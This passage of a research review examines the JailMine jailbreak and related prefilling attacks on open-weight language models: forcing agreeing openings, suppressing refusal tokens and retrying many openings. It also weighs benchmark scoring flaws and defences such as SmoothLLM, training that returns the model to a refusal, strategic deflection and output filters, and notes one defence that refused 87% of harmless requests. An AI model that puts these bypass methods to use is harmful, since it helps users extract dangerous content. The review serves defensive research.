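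The rewritten paper appears to use a stricter test. It names Llama Guard 3 as the judge and requires a second classifier to confirm that the reply is relevant to the request. The average success rates of JailMine and the three methods it was originally compared with are the same as in 2024, to the nearest percentage point. A new judge and an extra condition would normally change at least some of these rates. Also, the paper's reference for Llama Guard 3 leads to Llama Guard 2. It is therefore unclear whether Li and colleagues scored the replies again.

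In 2024, Li and colleagues trained the sorting model on replies to the 100 JailbreakBench requests and then used the same requests as a test set. In the rewritten paper, they explain that they chose AdvBench to keep the training and test requests separate. The separation is incomplete because 18 of the JailbreakBench requests come from AdvBench, but 18 out of 520 can hardly have affected the result. AdvBench is also repetitive. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that 24 of its 520 requests ask for instructions for making a bomb.

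### Agreeing to a request and fulfilling it

The rewritten paper's examples include only one JailMine output, Llama 2's reply to a request for ways to hurt people, which includes instructions for a barrel roll and a backflip. The paper defines a success as an output that is both harmful and relevant to the request, and these instructions seem to meet neither condition.

Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT to measure the difference between agreeing to a request and fulfilling it. It consists of 313 forbidden requests and a method for scoring replies. A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. With $r = 1$ for a refusal and $r = 0$ otherwise, and with $s$ and $c$ for the two ratings, the score is

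$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

Suppose the publisher's chat model answers the question about the murderer with "Sure, here is how the novel ends: the truth finally comes out." A test that only looks for refusal phrases would count this as a complete success. A StrongREJECT judge might rate it 1 for being specific and 2 for being convincing, which gives an overall score of 0.125. A reply that names the gardener and explains the motive could get an overall score of 1.

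To test StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies for how useful they would be to an attacker. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases gave scores 0.48 higher than the human ratings on average, while StrongREJECT's scores were only 0.01 higher. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also places StrongREJECT among the methods closest to human judgement. Souly and colleagues did not test Llama Guard, so their result does not show how much too high JailMine's rate is.

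They also found that the jailbreaks most successful at preventing refusals tended to make the answers worse. When they applied 37 jailbreaks to a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome, the most successful ones lowered the quality of its answers. GPT-4o also did worse on ordinary exam questions when these jailbreaks were applied. These jailbreaks change the prompt, for example by encoding or translating it, which can make the request harder to understand. JailMine leaves the request in plain language and may avoid some of this damage, but five randomly chosen tokens can send the answer in the wrong direction, as perhaps happened with the barrel roll. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) finds that failed jailbreaks often produce irrelevant, empty or vague answers.

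Nobody appears to have published StrongREJECT scores for JailMine or an independent replication of its results, although Li and colleagues say they have released their code. A useful replication would save every reply, have people rate a sample of them, and give plain prefilling the same number of tries as JailMine.

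## Countermeasures and tests on newer models

In the abstract of the 2024 JailMine paper, Li and colleagues claim high success rates "even in the face of evolving defensive strategies", but in that version they tested no defences and attacked each model as its developer had released it. They suggested that models should refuse in more varied ways, because a short list of phrases covered nearly all the refusals in their study. More variety would make JailMine's list of denial tokens less complete, but it would do little against the agreeing sentence, which JailMine forces without using the list and which was enough on its own to jailbreak Llama 3 and Mistral 7B.

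### Defences that act on the prompt

The rewritten paper reports how often the attack succeeded on AdvBench against three defences. Extra safety fine-tuning trains the model on more examples of safe replies. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the resulting replies. Prompt Adversarial Tuning adds a string of tokens to every prompt, chosen by a search to make the model refuse harmful requests.

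| Model | No defence | Extra safety fine-tuning | SmoothLLM | Prompt Adversarial Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96% | 63% | 79% | 79% |
| Llama 2 13B | 96% | 68% | 83% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 85% | 75% | 71% |
| Gemma 7B | 90% | 87% | 64% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 85% | 63% | 58% |
| Average | 96% | 77% | 73% | 67% |

Li and colleagues conclude that existing defences mainly detect suspicious prompts and do not fix the underlying weakness. Extra fine-tuning fits this description poorly, because it changes the model's parameters and detects nothing. It had the smallest average effect of the three defences, but it is the only one that matters much for an open-weight model. People who run the model themselves can leave out SmoothLLM and Prompt Adversarial Tuning, which work outside the network, but they cannot remove the fine-tuning if the developer has released only the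 fine-tuned model.

The table also doesn't show whether JailMine is harder to stop than other attacks, because Li and colleagues did not test those attacks against these three defences. SmoothLLM works against GCG because changing a few characters is often enough to break GCG's suffix. JailMine doesn't use a suffix, but SmoothLLM still lowered its success rate by 23 points, perhaps because the model misread some of the garbled requests.

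Li and colleagues also considered filters that measure a prompt's perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text improbable:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens of the prompt. GCG's suffixes of arbitrary tokens have a high perplexity, so a filter can block them. Li and colleagues found that perplexity was lower for JailMine than for GCG, and slightly higher than for PAIR and GPTFuzzer. But JailMine sends the request unchanged, so a perplexity filter cannot distinguish the attack from the same request typed by an ordinary user.

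A filter that checks the subject of a request would catch JailMine more easily than PAIR, which disguises the request. But Rachidy and colleagues point out that an attack on the logits begins after the prompt has passed any filter, and that filters on the reply are useful only for closed models. Someone who runs an open-weight model controls the software and can switch off both kinds of filter, so any remaining protection has to be in the model's parameters.

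### Training a model to return to a refusal

Bach and colleagues attribute shallow safety alignment to how models are trained. The loss is summed over all the tokens in the reply, and they argue that the early tokens change the parameters most, partly because every later token depends on them. They compared a Llama 3.1 model's predictions before and after safety training using the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence was about 1.8 at the start of the reply and about 0.5 some twenty tokens later.

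Qi and colleagues proposed a direct remedy. They give the model a harmful request together with the beginning of a harmful answer, and train it to continue with a refusal. If $x$ is the request, $h_1$ to $h_k$ are the tokens of the harmful beginning and $r$ is the refusal, the training lowers

$$L = -\log p(r \mid x, h_1, \dots, h_k)$$

For the publisher's chat model, a training example could begin with "Sure, here is how the novel ends: The murderer is" and continue with "I'm sorry, I cannot reveal the ending." Such examples teach the model that it can refuse at any point in a reply, so an attacker can no longer control the whole reply by controlling its first words.

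In a test by Bach and colleagues, this cut the success rate of prefilling on Llama 2 7B from 23.0% to 0.8%. Their own method, which lowers the logits of tokens that the model preferred more strongly before safety training than after it, reduced it to 0.5%. It was less effective on newer models, which were also much easier to attack without a defense. The rate fell from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen 3 8B and from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Scores on five tests of general ability dropped by at most 1.2 percentage points.

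Other researchers have since deepened safety training in different ways. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a staged form of training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, it suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, averaged over three models. According to the paper, this is why the models resisted prefilling better.

In November 2026, researchers at J.P. Morgan published a test on a wider range of models in *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The paper is mainly about defending against attackers who edit a model's parameters to remove its tendency to refuse, but the researchers also include the remedy of Qi and colleagues. They use 86 agreeing phrases as the forced beginnings and test the result with other phrases. Averaged over eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the harm score under prefilling fell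 from 0.339 to 0.036. These are average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, not shares of successful attacks, so they can't be compared with the percentages above.

Training against prefilling accounts for only part of the improvement. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the harm score was 0.101 without any defence, 0.062 when Brugere and colleagues left out that training, and 0.022 when they included it. They also show that a low harm score can be misleading. One rival defence averaged 0.003 under prefilling across the eight models, but it refused 87% of harmless requests on one of them. INSEP refused at most 22% of harmless requests on any model, about twice the highest rate among the undefended models.

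### Training a model to answer a harmless question

A model that returns to a refusal still needs words such as "cannot" to express it. Rachidy and colleagues argue that this leaves it vulnerable to attackers who suppress those words throughout the reply. Their alternative, strategic deflection, trains the model to follow the agreeing opening with an answer to a harmless question on the same subject. If a reader forced the publisher's model to begin with "Sure, here is how the novel ends:", it might then explain how crime writers construct a final chapter.

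To create the training data, Rachidy and colleagues started with 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o turn each one into a harmless question. A request for ways to steal from a museum, for instance, became a question about how museums protect their collections. They combined each request with 34 agreeing phrases, and for each combination had Mistral 7B write a harmless and a harmful reply that both began with the phrase. This gave them 3,400 pairs of replies. They then trained the models to prefer the harmless reply $y^+$ to the harmful reply $y^-$ by lowering

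$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \beta \log p(y^- \mid x)\Big) - \lambda \log p(y^+ \mid x)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The first term falls as the harmless reply becomes more likely relative to the harmful one. The second term falls as the harmless reply becomes more likely, regardless of the harmful one, which keeps the model's writing from deteriorating. Because both replies begin with the same agreeing phrase, the model can learn the difference only from the text after that phrase.

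The researchers tested the models with an attack similar to JailMine. It forces every reply to begin with the same words of agreement and suppresses a list of refusal words throughout the reply. The table gives the attack's success rates on AdvBench, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model.

| Model | No added defence | Return to refusal (Qi and colleagues) | Harmless answer (Rachidy and colleagues) |
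|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92.6% | 59.4% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89.3% | – | 8.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | – | 13.1% |

Qi and colleagues' remedy did far worse in this test than in the one by Bach and colleagues, where it left an attack success rate of 0.8% on the same model. The two tests used different judges and forced openings, but the most likely reason for the gap is the suppression of refusal words. JailMine lies between the two attacks, since a model that had learned to return to a refusal could still do so once the forced opening ends.

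The bigger problem for both defences is that JailMine makes many tries. If a model deflects, the judge model rejects the harmless answer and JailMine moves on to its next opening. A defence that holds in 99% of independent tries still has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300. Low success rates for a single forced opening are therefore likely to overstate the protection against an attack that tries many openings. None of these studies ran JailMine, so its success rate against a model with deeper safety training is unknown.

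Strategic deflection had few side effects. Accuracy on four short tests of general ability hardly changed, and plain harmful requests succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. However, its protection against the attack depends heavily on the training formula. When Rachidy and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on the same data with DPO, a more common method, the attack still succeeded 72.6% of the time.

### Prefilling tests on newer models

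JailMine's five target models came out in 2023 and 2024. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI published a much larger study of prefilling. It covers 50 open-weight models from six developers, including reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The researchers used 179 clearly harmful requests and 23 kinds of prefill, with five versions of each kind for every request. They counted a reply as harmful only if two judge models agreed that it was and one of them rated it at least 4 out of 5 for usefulness to an attacker.

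They analysed six recent models in more detail. A generic agreement to help succeeded for 19.6% of requests on average, and one that named the task succeeded for 47.1%. With all 23 kinds available, nearly every model gave a harmful reply to almost every request, and the most resistant of the six did so for 75%. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

JailMine's opening sentence names the task, so it resembles the prefills that had an average success rate of 47.1% in Struppek and colleagues' tests. In Li and colleagues' test, the sentence alone succeeded for 69% of requests on average. The two tests used different requests and judges, but Struppek and colleagues counted a success if any of five versions worked, which should have raised their figure. An agreeing sentence therefore seems to be a weaker attack on recent models than it was on those of 2024,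 and JailMine would depend more on its search.

It is hard to predict how well that search would work. JailMine keeps the agreeing sentence fixed and varies the five tokens after it, whereas Struppek and colleagues varied the whole approach. Their results show that successful openings exist for nearly every model, but JailMine might not find them. Reasoning models complicate this further because JailMine's published procedure assumes that the model starts its answer immediately.

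Struppek and colleagues relied on automated judges and did not check whether the harmful replies were factually correct. Their study is also limited because most of the requests asked for general information rather than help with a difficult technical problem. Some of the latest models resisted prefilling better than earlier ones, but no model in the study was fully robust.

### Suppressing harmful answers or removing them

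The logit-gap study by Li and Liu (2025, revised 2026) suggests that safety training mostly changes how likely a model is to begin an answer. If training instead removed harmful information from the model, forcing an opening would be pointless. Li and Liu tested three small models on AdvBench requests before and after safety training. The logit gap between refusing and agreeing widened for 97.5% to 99.8% of the requests, depending on the model.

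| Model | Median gap before training | Median gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | −3.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.8 | 12.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.4 | 14.8 |

A logit gap of 12.7 makes the top refusing token about 330,000 times as likely as the top agreeing one, so Llama 3.2 1B would almost never begin by agreeing under normal sampling. But the gap applies only to the first token, and an attacker can overcome a gap of any size by setting an agreeing token's logit to plus infinity.

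The logit gap alone does not show whether the model still has the information. The prefilling studies are better evidence, because models that normally refuse often give detailed harmful answers once the opening is written for them. Some of those answers may be wrong, but Struppek and colleagues expect most to be largely correct, and it would be surprising if models that answer ordinary questions accurately were unreliable only on harmful ones.

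Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model before they release it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), an article in The Next Web, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

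The removal raised the model's failure rate on the test from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the ability in place. Hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep, so hacking ability may be especially hard to remove. Removal might work better for specialised facts with few legitimate uses. Where it works, it protects against JailMine and every other jailbreak, because an attacker cannot extract information the model does not contain.

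Someone who has the parameters can also train the model further, which may undo a defence or teach the model what its developer left out. After Brugere and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on harmful examples for 100 steps, its harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without any defence, so INSEP gave practically no protection. Better resistance to forced openings would make misuse less convenient, but would not secure an open-weight model against a user willing to retrain it.

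### Restrictions on closed models

Companies that keep their models' parameters secret have more options, because customers can reach the model only through the company's software. These companies can prevent customers from prefilling a reply, although Struppek and colleagues note that several providers' interfaces allow it. They can also withhold the output tokens' probabilities or return only the highest few. These limits matter because researchers, including Wang and colleagues, have since demonstrated related attacks that need less access than JailMine does.

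Companies can also have a second model check each reply before the customer sees it. This output filter works no matter how the reply begins. It would catch JailMine's successes unusually easily, because JailMine's search ends only when Llama Guard labels a reply harmful. A service that ran the same version of Llama Guard on its output would block every reply that Li and colleagues counted as a success. An attacker would have to search for harmful replies that the filter misses. These exist, because Llama Guard 2 is not perfectly reliable, but they would be harder to find.

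A service can also detect harmful replies from the model's internal state. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this state distinguishes harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as the reply gets longer. The signal is much stronger at inserted copies of the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn than in the text of the reply itself. A service could therefore insert these tokens from time to time, read the internal state and stop a harmful reply partway through. With an open-weight model, the user could remove the check.
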